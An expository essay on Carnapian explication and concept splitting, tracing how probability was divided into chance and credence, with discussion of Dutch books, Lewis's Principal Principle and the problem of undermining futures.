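# Concept Splitting in Explication and the Division of Agency into Parts

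## What explication is, and what it means to split a concept

Explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purposes in a theory. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the method its standard description in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Mineralogists explicated hardness when they adopted a scratching test. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union explicated "planet" with a three-part definition that excluded Pluto. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats the planet case as largely unproblematic.

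Some explications end with more than one concept. Carnap found two concepts behind the word "probability", and several researchers now propose to divide agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of ends, into parts such as planning and goal-directedness. Whether the success of earlier splits is a reason to expect the newer proposals to succeed depends on what sort of division each one makes.

### Carnap's method

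One of Carnap's standard examples is the everyday concept *fish*, which serves a fishmonger well and for a long time covered whales. Zoologists needed a different concept, so they replaced *fish* with one that Carnap labelled *piscis*, which means roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate".

Explication has two stages. In the first, one clarifies the explicandum. With "fish", for example, one specifies that the topic is the animal, not the sign of the zodiac, and then describes the concept informally through clear cases and clear non-cases, since an inexact concept has no exact definition. In the second stage, one introduces the explicatum by stating explicit rules for its use in the vocabulary of the target theory, here biology. These rules usually take the form of a definition, though Carnap allowed other forms. He thought that explicata could be more or less adequate, but that none could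 be the correct one. He judged their adequacy by four criteria, each a matter of degree: similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

Similarity is the hardest of these to pin down. The explicatum must take over the explicandum's function in the contexts that matter for the purpose at hand, but it need not cover the same things. *Piscis*, for example, excludes whales, which were once clear cases of fish. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015), the philosopher Georg Brun argues that the two need not even overlap. Set theorists have two standard replacements for the number two, Zermelo's {{∅}} and von Neumann's {∅, {∅}}. These are different sets, so they cannot both be what "two" already stood for, yet each can serve as the number two in arithmetic.

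Carnap also required the explicatum to be more exact. Brun requires only that it be no vaguer, because *piscis* would improve on *fish* even if its boundary were just as blurred. *Piscis* excludes whales, so biologists can formulate more generalisations about it. This makes it more fruitful in Carnap's sense, since a fruitful concept figures in many general statements, which are laws in an empirical science and theorems in logic. Simplicity mostly serves to choose between explicata that do about equally well on the other criteria.

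Fruitfulness often has to take priority over similarity to the everyday concept. Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, point out that everyday concepts can carry content that would mislead theorists if the explicatum preserved it. A proposal to split a concept may therefore depart considerably from ordinary usage, provided that the split makes it possible to formulate general statements that nobody could formulate before.

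### Where a split can enter

The first stage of explication may split an ambiguous word into separate meanings. This is trivial in the zodiac example, but it was less so for "confirmation", the relation between evidence and the hypothesis it supports. Carnap at first failed to separate two meanings of the word in parts of his own book, and he distinguished them in the preface to the second edition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H *absolutely* when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds a fixed threshold. It confirms H *incrementally* when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without the evidence. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent. A clue that raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 per cent confirms guilt incrementally but not absolutely. A weak alibi that lowers the probability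 from 95 to 90 per cent still confirms guilt absolutely, because the probability remains above the threshold, but not incrementally.

The distinction removed a paradox. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible principles of confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Take any evidence E and any hypothesis H, however unrelated. The claim "E and H" entails E, and evidence confirms any claim that entails it, so E confirms "E and H". But "E and H" also entails H, and whatever confirms a claim confirms its consequences, so E confirms H. The first step is sound for incremental confirmation (leaving aside probabilities of 0 and 1) but can fail for absolute confirmation, while the second is sound for absolute confirmation but can fail for incremental confirmation. The argument therefore works only if "confirms" changes meaning between the two steps.

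In other cases the explicandum looks like a single concept until the second stage, when no one explicatum can meet every requirement. Brun's example is the amount of information in a statement, which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Carnap tried to explicate in 1953. They wanted the information in "A and B" to equal the sum of the information in A and in B if and only if A and B have no factual consequence in common. They also wanted the amounts to add up for independent basic statements, such as "the first ball is red" and "the third ball is not heavy". These requirements conflict because both statements entail "the first ball is red or the third ball is not heavy", which is a factual claim, so the first requirement prohibits the sum that the second demands.

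Bar-Hillel and Carnap concluded that they needed two explicata. For a statement with probability p, the measure 1 − p meets the condition about common consequences, and −log₂ p meets the condition about independence. For example, two independent statements, each with probability 1/2, have values of 1/2 each and 3/4 together under 1 − p, but one bit each and two bits together under −log₂ p.

In practice the stages overlap. Brun notes that people sometimes notice a subtle ambiguity only when they try out and compare rival explicata. It may then be a matter of judgement whether the word always had two meanings or the theory split one concept into two.

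### Senses and components

Confirmation and information both split into *senses*, which are different concepts that one word had covered. Each sense can be used without the other. For example, you don't have to combine absolute and incremental confirmation to get a genuine concept of confirmation.

When a concept is split into *components*, the parts are also supposed to make up the original together. For example, *piscis* is defined so that an animal counts only if it is cold-blooded, aquatic and a vertebrate. A lizard is not aquatic, a dolphin is not cold-blooded, and a squid is not a vertebrate, so none of them counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a classification of methods that draws a similar distinction. It places explication under "transformative" analysis and breaking down a concept under "decompositional" analysis. One can do both at once, as with *piscis*, but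 successfully replacing a concept does not show that anyone has found its constituents.

The two kinds of split therefore need different evidence. To support a split into senses, we have to show that people had been equivocating, and that puzzles disappear or better generalisations become possible once they stop. We don't have to say how the senses combine. A split into components requires showing that the parts can be identified separately, saying how they combine, and checking that the combination covers the cases the original concept covered and leaves out nothing important. A concept could meet every requirement for a split into senses and still have no components. So the success of Carnap's distinction between two kinds of confirmation is not direct evidence that another concept has components. At most, it gives us a reason to look for them, since it shows that a familiar word can have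 structure that we hadn't noticed.

Some cases are harder to classify. Shepherd and Justus cite work on innateness which found that the concept conflates three features of a trait: fixity (roughly, resistance to change), typicality for the species, and teleology, or having a purpose. In everyday thought these look like components of one property. But in biological systems they often don't occur together, so a theory that required all three would contain few laws about innateness. For scientific purposes, it works better to treat them as separate concepts.

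Both sorts of split differ from a graded scale. The scientific concept of temperature replaced *cold*, *warm*, *hot* and *warmer* with a single quantity. Cases on such a scale differ in degree and can all be put in one order. If one case exceeds another in one respect but falls short of it in a second, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two respects, a single scale does not fit and splitting the concept is worth considering.

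A concept may also deserve to be abandoned. Shepherd and Justus discuss evidence that people sometimes take free will to require an "executive self", something beyond a person's mental states and capacities. If there is no such self, dividing that part of the concept more finely would only describe more precisely something that doesn't exist.

### A test for hidden senses

The narrator of Melville's *Moby-Dick* says that the whale is a fish. He knows that the naturalist Linnaeus disagrees, and he grants Linnaeus's point that whales have lungs and warm blood. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers uses the passage as an example of a dispute that is merely about words, and proposes a way to detect such disputes without needing a definition of the contested word.

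To test whether a dispute is verbal, one bars the disputed word and asks the parties to state some part of their disagreement without it. With "fish" barred, both can agree that whales resemble typical fish in their superficial qualities and mammals in the respects that matter to biology. If they disagree about nothing else, the dispute was verbal. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers has a variant he calls the subscript gambit. One person might define freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. One calls these freedom₁ and freedom₂, drops the plain word, and checks whether the two people still disagree. They might differ on whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, in which case their dispute is real and now clearer. If they agree on everything about freedom₁ and freedom₂ but still argue about which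 is *really* freedom, Chalmers sees little left to settle except how people use a word.

The test has limits, some of which Chalmers acknowledges. Its result applies only to a particular pair of disputants, since others may use the same words to disagree about facts. It also fails where the language has no other words for the subject. If a language's only moral word were "good", barring it would leave people unable to express a moral dispute, but wouldn't show that the dispute was verbal. Chalmers thinks that in English such exceptions arise only for especially primitive concepts. Carnap held that many of the main disputes in philosophy are verbal, while Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, believes that more of them are substantive.

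The test has a further limit as a way of dividing concepts, because it finds senses and can miss the components within one. Two zoologists who share the definition of *piscis* have no dispute for the test to expose, although their concept has three components.

### Does explication change the subject?

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who preferred to describe ordinary concepts as they are, objected in 1963 that giving exact rules for a scientific concept changes the subject instead of solving a philosophical problem about an everyday concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. He did not object to explication within the sciences.

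Carnap replied that everyday and scientific language form a continuum, and that people often deceive themselves in thinking they know how to use an ordinary concept. He held that the concept's imprecision causes problems, and that a more precise replacement can do the same job without them. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, find this unconvincing. They argue that Strawson never needed a sharp boundary between everyday and scientific language, and that a concept that causes trouble in a philosopher's puzzle may work perfectly well everywhere else. They also argue, against later defenders of Carnap, that a proof about the explicatum does not carry over to the old question if the explicatum differs considerably from the explicandum, and that explication gains little if the two hardly differ.

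Brun answers by asking what the explicatum is for. Botanists count aubergines and bananas as berries and exclude strawberries. A cook may fairly complain that this changes the subject, but a botanist has no reason to. On this view, an explication changes the subject when the new concept cannot take over the uses that prompted the work, and listing those uses in advance helps guard against this. Brun concedes Strawson's point where the ordinary concept is itself the object of study. That seems the right place to draw the line, though Schroeder and Preston's dilemma still applies to anyone who hopes to answer an everyday question by proving something about a technical term. Splitting a concept increases the risk of changing the subject, because each part takes over only some of the old uses. Someone has to say which part takes over which question, and whether any question is left out.

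### Systems of concepts

Carnap described explication as if it replaced one concept at a time, but Brun argues that this never strictly happens. The rules for *piscis* use the concepts *cold-blooded* and *vertebrate*, which may themselves need explication, so one replacement can lead to a chain of others. Fruitfulness is also mainly a property of the theory in which a concept occurs. Carnap's contemporary Nelson Goodman therefore judged similarity by comparing a whole set of old concepts, and the relations among them, with a set of new ones.

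Splitting a concept produces a small system of concepts. Each part might be exact on its own while its connections to the other parts and to neighbouring concepts remain obscure. A division therefore needs to account for those connections with bridge principles, which are laws, norms or theorems that link the parts.

People often say that dividing a concept makes it more *tractable*, a word with two senses. A concept is conceptually tractable if it is open to exact definition, measurement and proof. Schroeder and Preston use "intractable" in the corresponding sense, for a concept that lacks the determinacy a proof requires. A problem is computationally tractable if a machine can solve it with a reasonable amount of computation. Neither kind of tractability implies the other. The best move in a chess position has an exact definition, but in most positions no computer can find it by searching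 every continuation to the end. Conversely, a program that uses little computation can predict tolerably well which photographs people will find beautiful, without anyone having defined beauty. A division that yields exact definitions may therefore count as a success of the kind Carnap had in mind, even if every calculation takes as much computation as before.

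## How probability was divided into chance and credence

Mathematicians usually date the theory of probability from 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how two gamblers should share the stakes of an unfinished game. For most of the next two centuries, mathematicians used a single notion of probability to measure both how readily an event happens and how strongly a sensible person should expect it.

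Pierre-Simon Laplace's definition of probability could be read as describing either chance or credence. He defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it occurs divided by the total number of cases, provided that all the cases are equally possible. Calling the six faces of a die equally possible can mean that the die's symmetry gives each face the same tendency to land upwards, or that a gambler has no reason to expect one face more than another. Both readings give each face a probability of 1/6 if the die is known to be symmetrical, so the ambiguity did no harm in simple dice games.

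In 1837, Siméon-Denis Poisson used a coin of unknown bias to distinguish chance from credence. Every real coin has some asymmetry, so its chance of landing heads is not exactly 1/2. But someone who has no idea which side the asymmetry favours has no more reason to expect heads than tails, so for that person the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. Poisson therefore used "chance" for a property of the event itself, known or unknown, and "probability" for a person's reason to believe that the event will occur. Antoine Augustin Cournot drew a similar line in 1843 between objective and subjective probability. He attributed chance events to the meeting of independent chains of causes, such as those that lead a traveller to choose a train and those that derail it.

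### Carnap's two explicanda

Later theorists still defended a single definition of probability despite these distinctions. Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician, defined it as the limit of a relative frequency in an endless series of trials, and held that a single event has no probability. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys defined it as the degree of belief that the evidence makes reasonable. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* quotes a 1961 preface in which Jeffreys was still complaining that his opponents never mentioned his criticisms of frequency definitions.

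Carnap argued in 1945 that this controversy was futile because the two sides were explicating different concepts, which he called probability₁ and probability₂. Probability₁ is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and Carnap took it to be a logical relation between statements. Probability₂ is the relative frequency of a property in the long run, such as the share of a die's throws that land six. Jeffreys had a theory of probability₁ and von Mises had a theory of probability₂, so each was wrong only in rejecting the other's concept.

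One of Carnap's examples shows how easily people mistake probability₁, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, for a relative frequency. Suppose someone has observed 30 things, and 20 of them had a property M. This is the evidence e. The hypothesis h is that one further thing, not yet observed, also has M. On a simple rule of inductive logic, e confirms h to degree 2/3, which is also the relative frequency of M in the sample.

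But the frequency is part of what e states. The claim that e confirms h to degree 2/3 relates two statements, as "e entails h" would, and it would hold even if e were false and nobody had observed anything. Observing another thousand things would tell us more about the long-run frequency of M, which might be 1/2 or 9/10, but no observation could refute the claim about confirmation. A larger sample would give h a new degree of confirmation on the new evidence, but the old degree would still be correct for the old evidence.

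The degree of confirmation need not even match the sample frequency. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, sets out Carnap's later system, in which the degree of confirmation is

(m + λγ) / (n + λ)

where n is the size of the sample, m is the number of things in it that have M, γ is the probability of M before any observations, and λ fixes how much weight γ receives against the observations. Carnap thought that λ should be 1 or 2. With γ = 1/2 and λ = 2, the example gives (20 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 21/32, or about 0.656. Setting λ to 0 would bring back 2/3, but then a single observed thing with M would make it certain that the next one has M too.

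By Chalmers's test, the quarrel between von Mises and Jeffreys was partly verbal. Without the word "probability", they could have agreed about how often a die lands six and that 20 cases out of 30 give h some support. They would still have disagreed about whether such support has an exact measure. Carnap worked mainly on this problem from 1942 until his death in 1970, and he met serious difficulties. One of the best known, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, is that when a language has names for infinitely many things, a universal law such as "all ravens are black" can receive probability 0 however many black ravens people have seen. Carnap got around this by measuring the confirmation of the law's next instance (that the next raven will be black) instead of the confirmation of the law itself.

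### From confirmation to credence

Philosophers now usually divide probability into credence and chance rather than into Carnap's two concepts. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), praised Carnap for distinguishing two concepts but thought he had picked slightly the wrong two. Lewis replaced degree of confirmation with credence, and long-run frequency with chance, which applies to a single event. He expected the new concepts to have much the same roles as the old ones.

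Credence is a fact about a particular believer, whereas Carnap wanted a degree of confirmation to depend only on the evidence, the hypothesis and the rules of a formal language. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have reconstructed a scientist's credences by starting from a confirmation measure and updating it on all the scientist's evidence.

The theory of credence is older than Carnap's paper. Frank Ramsey developed it in 1926 in response to John Maynard Keynes, who also believed in logical relations of probability between statements. Ramsey objected that he could not perceive any such relations, and proposed measuring people's beliefs by their actions. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar position.

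The simplest way to measure credence is with a bet, such as a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. The price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket measures her credence in rain, so a price of 60p means a credence of 0.6.

This measure also gives a reason why credences should obey the axioms of probability. Credences that break them expose a person to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she considers fair one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose a ball is about to be drawn from an urn, and her credence is 0.3 that it will be red, 0.3 that it will be blue, and 0.5 that it will be red or blue. The last number should be 0.6. A bookmaker sells her a £1 ticket on red and another on blue for 30p each, and buys from her a £1 ticket on "red or blue" for 50p. She pays 60p and receives 50p. If the ball is red or blue, she wins £1 on one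 of her tickets and owes £1 on the ticket she sold; if it is any other colour, no ticket pays out. Either way, she loses 10p.

| Ball | Ticket on red | Ticket on blue | Ticket she sold on "red or blue" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +70p | −30p | −50p | −10p |
| Blue | −30p | +70p | −50p | −10p |
| Any other colour | −30p | −30p | +50p | −10p |

If her credence in "red or blue" had been 0.7, the bookmaker could have reversed every bet and again won 10p. A bookmaker can use similar bets to exploit anyone who has a negative credence, or a credence other than 1 in something certain. If someone's credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at her own prices can guarantee her a loss. Each bet has an expected gain of zero by her credences, so the whole set does too, whereas a set that lost money in every case would have an expected gain below zero.

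There are several ways to resist the argument. A person might dislike gambling, or might accept each bet alone but refuse all three together. Money is also a poor unit, because a second thousand pounds is usually worth less to someone than the first. Ramsey devised a method that avoids this last problem. He first looked for a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that a distant coin will land heads. If she prefers one prize to the other but is indifferent between "prize A if heads, prize B if tails" and the reverse, her credence in heads must be 1/2. Gambles on that coin then give a scale of value, since an outcome she likes exactly as much as such a gamble lies halfway between the two prizes. One can use this scale to measure her other credences. Suppose that a prize is worth 10 to her and getting nothing is worth 0. If she is indifferent between a certain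 outcome worth 7 and receiving the prize only if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7. Leonard Savage later derived credences and values together from a person's preferences.

All these methods assume that people choose by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. This assumption led Ramsey, in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, to stop treating subjective probability as a psychological quantity and treat it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. The methods may therefore assign no exact credence to someone whose choices do not fit that theory.

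Credence also did not take over every use of probability₁. Two jurors who have heard the same evidence might have credences of 0.2 and 0.9 in the defendant's guilt. Neither is open to a Dutch book if each juror's credences satisfy the probability axioms, but we still want to know how strongly the evidence supports guilt. Carnap's pair of concepts covered that question, and the modern pair leaves it out. Lewis required credences to be reasonable as well as consistent with the axioms, but he did not say what makes them reasonable. Maher continues to explicate probability₁, under the name "inductive probability", and he admits that in ordinary use many such probabilities have no numerical value.

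### From frequency to chance

Splitting a concept can evidently be useful even if one of the parts remains obscure, as chance does. Physicists rely on chance constantly, and they can test claims about it without asking what anyone believes. For example, a tritium atom has about a 5.5 per cent chance of decaying within a year. Of a million such atoms, about 55,000 should decay in that time, give or take a few hundred, and physicists can check this by counting. Loewer (2004) points out in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* that quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics both posit chances, but that there is little agreement about what chance is.

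Chance is not the same thing as frequency, the obvious candidate, because the two can differ. If someone tosses a fair coin once and then melts it down, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, while the chance was 1/2. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so the frequency usually differs from the chance there too. Lewis argued more generally that in a series of tosses with the same chance of heads (other than 0 or 1), every possible frequency has some chance of occurring. The frequency therefore has some chance of differing from the chance of heads, which would be impossible if they were the same thing.

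An infinite series does not solve the problem, because the limit of a frequency depends on the order of the results. If heads and tails alternate forever, the frequency of heads has a limit of 1/2, but if the same results are rearranged so that two heads precede each tail, the limit is 2/3. Also, no one tosses a coin forever, so a frequency theorist has to appeal to the frequency that *would* have emerged. Lewis denied that there is such a frequency, because countless different series might have followed, each with some chance of doing so, though perhaps an infinitesimal one.

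Karl Popper had held a frequency theory himself, but he gave it up in the 1950s because of a different sort of case. In this case, a long series of throws is made with a loaded die that lands six a quarter of the time, except for three throws made with a fair die. Those three throws belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is about 1/4, yet the probability of a six on each of them is 1/6. A frequency theorist can exclude them by requiring that all the throws in a series be made under the same conditions. Popper concluded that probability belongs to the conditions. He called it a *propensity*, the tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce a certain result.

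Critics complain that this names chance without explaining it. Propensities also fit badly with some probability calculations. Suppose two machines make equal numbers of screws, and 1 per cent of the old machine's screws and 3 per cent of the new machine's are faulty. The probability that a faulty screw came from the new machine is 3/4, but a screw has no tendency to have come from anywhere. Lewis could avoid this difficulty because he defined conditional chance as a ratio of two chances, so he did not have to read it as a tendency.

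Lewis holds that chance depends on a time as well as a proposition and a possible world. His example is a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78 per cent at 11:45. She reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100 per cent. A friend waiting outside may still have a credence of 0.42 that she succeeded an hour later, because people can be uncertain about past events even though those events have no chance of being otherwise.

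Chance and credence are thus different senses of "probability", not components of it. Tritium atoms had chances of decaying before anyone had beliefs, and a person can have a credence about the millionth digit of π, which is not a matter of chance. Lewis connected the two with a norm he called the Principal Principle, under which a person who knows the chance of an outcome and has no more direct information about it should adopt that chance as her credence.

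This still leaves open what facts in the world make a chance what it is. Lewis's later answer, his *best-system account*, is Humean: it follows David Hume in trying to do without hidden powers or necessities. Chances are the probabilities in whichever system of laws, as a true description of the world's whole history, past and future, best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit. A system fits well if it gives the actual history a high probability. If that history contained a million coin tosses in no apparent order, of which 500,812 landed heads, a list of every result would be very informative but far too complicated. A law that set the chance of heads at 0.500812 would fit slightly better than one that set it at 0.5, but it would be less simple. The best system would therefore probably set the chance at 0.5, so chance depends on the pattern of events but is not the same as frequency.

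One problem with this account is that today's chances depend partly on what happens later, since future tosses are part of the pattern. Another is that someone has to decide what counts as simple and how much weight to give simplicity. In *On Chance*, Ismael calls her view half-Humean and argues that Humeans should not try to reduce chances to facts that do not involve chance. In *Chance and Necessity*, Spohn treats chance as something we project onto the world from our own attitudes. None of these positions has won general acceptance.

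### Objections to the division

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that there was only one concept of probability to explicate. *Probability in logical empiricism* describes him as the logical empiricist who developed the frequency interpretation most intensively. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the probability of recovery is 70 per cent. On Reichenbach's view, this is the frequency of recovery among similar patients, which the doctor applies to the individual case to make a decision. He hoped to treat the probability of a scientific hypothesis likewise, as the frequency with which hypotheses of its kind succeed.

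Maher's example of a trick coin is a good reply to Reichenbach. An onlooker knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The physical probability that it will land heads is therefore 0 or 1, and the onlooker knows that it is not 1/2. Yet 1/2 is a reasonable credence in heads. Reichenbach could answer that this credence reports a frequency in a wider class, such as all the trick coins ever made. But suppose that 80 per cent of those have two heads. An onlooker who didn't know this would still be reasonable to give heads a credence of 1/2, so the credence does not report that frequency either.

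De Finetti held that credence is the only kind of probability. In the preface to his 1974 treatise, which Bayesian Spectacles reproduces, he wrote in capitals that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", and he compared objective probability to phlogiston and witches. He could still explain why people talk as if there were unknown chances. He had proved that anyone who considers the order of a series of trials irrelevant will have the same credences as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown chance.

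De Finetti's complaint differs from Reichenbach's. To deny that chances exist, de Finetti has to mean something by "chance" other than credence, so he presupposes the conceptual distinction and rejects one of the things distinguished. Lewis replied that a subjectivist has no reason to go so far, because people can believe propositions about the decay of tritium to some degree. They disagree about whether physicists who had properly considered all the evidence and agreed on a consistent set of credences could still be wrong about the chance of decay. If they could, chance is something more than their agreement. De Finetti would say they could not, and Spohn uses projectivism to try to reinterpret de Finetti's position so that talk of objective chance still makes sense.

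Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, rejected the search for things that "probability" stands for. As *Beyond Toulmin vs. Carnap on ‘Probability’* explains, he agreed with Carnap that no single thing fits every use of the word, but thought that looking for two things was no improvement. He regarded frequencies and relations of confirmation as evidence for a judgement, not as its meaning. In his view, "probably" only changes how firmly someone asserts the judgement. A guest who says "I shall probably come", for example, avoids making a definite promise.

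The same paper answers him with psychological research on how people think about uncertainty and randomness. The responses seem to fall into an objectivist group and a subjectivist group, which supports Carnap's belief that there were two concepts before scientists refined them. The author calls the results preliminary, and they do not show that the objective concept is Carnap's frequency, since Laplace's ratio of favourable cases fits them equally well. Conditionals also pose a difficulty for his view. In "if it will probably rain, take an umbrella", the speaker does not assert, even weakly, that it will rain, so "probably" must do something other than weaken an assertion. Whatever the right account of "probably", a physicist who says that a tritium atom has a 5.5 per cent chance of decaying within a year is not hesitantly claiming that it will decay.

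## The Principal Principle, and what a bridge principle does

A physicist can know the chance that a tritium atom will decay within a year and still ask how confident she should be that it will decay. This question hardly arose when one number was used for both chance and credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Carnap had linked his own two concepts by treating probability₁ as an estimate of probability₂. Lewis linked chance and credence with the Principal Principle, so named because he thought it captured everything we know about chance.

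### Chance as a guide to credence

Lewis stated the principle for a *reasonable initial credence function* C, meaning credences that a reasonable person could start from before she had any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a time t is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at t. Then

C(A | X and E) = x

According to the Principal Principle, a person's credence that a coin will land heads at noon, given that the chance of this is 0.7, should be 0.7. The principle concerns conditional credence, so it doesn't require people to match a chance they don't know. For example, someone with good reason to think that a fair coin is biased may reasonably have a credence in heads other than 1/2.

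Admissible evidence affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about its chance. Suppose a coin's centre of mass is off-centre and 86 of its last 100 tosses landed heads. This is excellent evidence that the chance of heads is above 50 per cent. But if someone remains certain that the chance is exactly 50 per cent, Lewis holds that her credence in heads on the next toss should also be 50 per cent. Her certainty may be unreasonable, but the evidence gives her no further reason to expect heads.

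A reliable witness's report that the noon toss landed heads, however, is inadmissible. The chance of heads just before noon was still 50 per cent, but someone who hears the report that afternoon should have a credence in heads close to 1. Information about chances can also be inadmissible. If the walker in Lewis's labyrinth learned at 11:00 that her chance of success would fall to 26 per cent by 11:30, she would know that she was going to take some bad turns.

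Lewis had no definition of admissibility, but he suggested that two kinds of information are normally admissible: facts about history up to time t, and facts about what the chances would be after any given course of history. He made an exception for a past that contained genuine prophets, since their prophecies would be evidence about the future. The principle would be empty if no evidence were admissible. It would be inconsistent if all evidence were, because it would require someone who already knew that the coin had landed heads to have a credence of 50 per cent in heads.

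Some later versions do without the notion. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) presents one in which credence in A should equal the initial chance of A *given all one's evidence*. Suppose the witness reports only that nine of ten fair tosses landed heads, and that the noon toss was one of the ten. Given that nine landed heads, the chance that any particular one did is 9/10, so someone who is certain that the witness is correct should have credence 9/10 that the noon toss landed heads.

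### Learning about a chance from frequencies

Suppose a coin has the same chance of heads on every toss, either 0.3 or 0.7, and a person has a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis. She sees the coin land heads once and updates by *conditionalization*, which means her new credence in each proposition is her old credence in it given the evidence.

| Credence | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.5 |
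| Chance is 0.7, after one head | (0.5 × 0.7) / 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Heads on the second toss, after one head | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.58 |

In each row, the Principal Principle sets her credence in heads at 0.7 given that the chance is 0.7, and at 0.3 given that the chance is 0.3. The last row also relies on the first toss being admissible evidence about the second. Everything else follows from the probability axioms and conditionalization.

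Without the principle, a person's credence in heads could be 0.3 given that the chance is 0.7, and 0.7 given that the chance is 0.3. Every head would then make her more confident that the chance of heads was low. Another person could have a credence of 0.5 in heads on either hypothesis, whatever the earlier results, and a thousand heads in a row would not change her opinion about the chance. Both people obey the probability axioms, so neither is open to a Dutch book. The axioms alone therefore do not make frequencies evidence about chances.

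Given the principle, seven heads in ten tosses raise credence in the 0.7 hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.97. Physicists rely on the same principle when they check a decay rate by counting atoms. Lewis pointed out that people may start with different credences, but that the principle fixes how probable the observed frequency is on each hypothesis about the chance. After enough tosses, most of a person's credence will go to hypotheses that put the chance close to the observed frequency, unless her starting credences were hopelessly biased.

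### Undermining futures

Lewis's own best-system account of chance turned out to conflict with his principle, because it makes today's chances depend partly on the future. To see the conflict in a simplified version of the account, suppose that only ten coin tosses ever take place, and that the chance of heads on each is the proportion of the ten that land heads. Let T be the proposition that the chance is 1/2. T is then true only if exactly five tosses land heads.

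If T is true, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1/1,024 before the first toss. But if all ten tosses landed heads, the chance of heads would be 1 and T would be false. Philosophers call such a future *undermining* because it has some chance of happening but would make the actual theory of chance false. Credence in ten heads given T should be 1/1,024 according to the Principal Principle, but it must also be 0 because ten heads is incompatible with T.

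Lewis saw the difficulty in 1980 and had no answer to it. Ned Hall, Michael Thau and Lewis himself published a repair in the journal *Mind* in 1994, Hall's paper being *Correcting the guide to objective chance*. Their New Principle is

C(A | H and T) = P(A | T)

where H is the history of the world so far, T is now the complete theory of chance, and P gives the present chances. Credence should equal the chance of A *given that T is true*, instead of the plain chance of A. In the example, the chance of ten heads given that exactly five tosses land heads is 0, so the contradiction disappears.

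The drawback is that credence no longer exactly matches chance. The chance of heads on both of the first two tosses is 1/4, but the New Principle requires a credence of 5/10 × 4/9, or about 0.222. The gap shrinks as the world gets larger. With a million tosses, half of them heads, the gap is about a quarter of a millionth, so the old principle remains an excellent approximation. Lewis concluded that nothing in a Humean world fits the old role of chance perfectly, but that something comes close enough to deserve the name.

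Ismael thinks this concession is unnecessary. In *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, she argues that people can use information about chance without conditionalizing on a theory of chance. Her rule is that credence in A should equal the average of the possible chances of A, weighted by one's credence in each. For the first toss of the 0.3-or-0.7 coin, this gives a credence of 0.5 without using credences conditional on the chance.

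Her rule has trouble with some Humean chances too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Levinstein and Spencer argue that the accounts that allow undermining also posit chances that break her rule. In the ten-toss world, for example, someone who adopted the chances under T as her credences would have a credence of 0.25 that the first two tosses land heads. But she would also have some credence in every other possible proportion of heads. Each proportion gives its own chance of two heads, and the average of these chances, weighted by her credences, is 0.275.

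Not everyone accepts Lewis's argument. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, lists seven works that endorse it but argues that the Principal Principle might not contradict Humeanism. People who think chances are propensities can avoid the dispute, since on their view ten heads in a row would be a surprising result of a fair arrangement and would not show that it was unfair.

### Attempts to justify the principle

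An obvious defense of the Principal Principle is circular. The defense is that someone who bets in line with the chances will very probably do better in the long run than someone who ignores them. But "very probably" here means "with a high chance", so we need the principle itself to conclude that we should *expect* the first person to do better. The philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that any attempt to justify a principle of this kind faces the same difficulties as attempts to justify induction, and that no justification can be found.

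Humeans might seem better placed, because on their account chances reflect what actually happens. If the best system gives every coin toss a 0.5 chance of heads, about half of all tosses probably land heads, which is a reason to have a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss. *From Chance to Credence* objects that this falls short of justifying the full principle. Some chancy events have few or no duplicates, so they have no large class of similar events to supply a frequency. A credence based on a known frequency is also less stable under new evidence than one based on a known chance. Suppose the first five of ten tosses land heads. Someone who knows that exactly half of the ten land heads should have a credence of 0 in heads on the sixth, while someone who knows only that each toss has an independent 0.5 chance of heads should still have a credence of 0.5.

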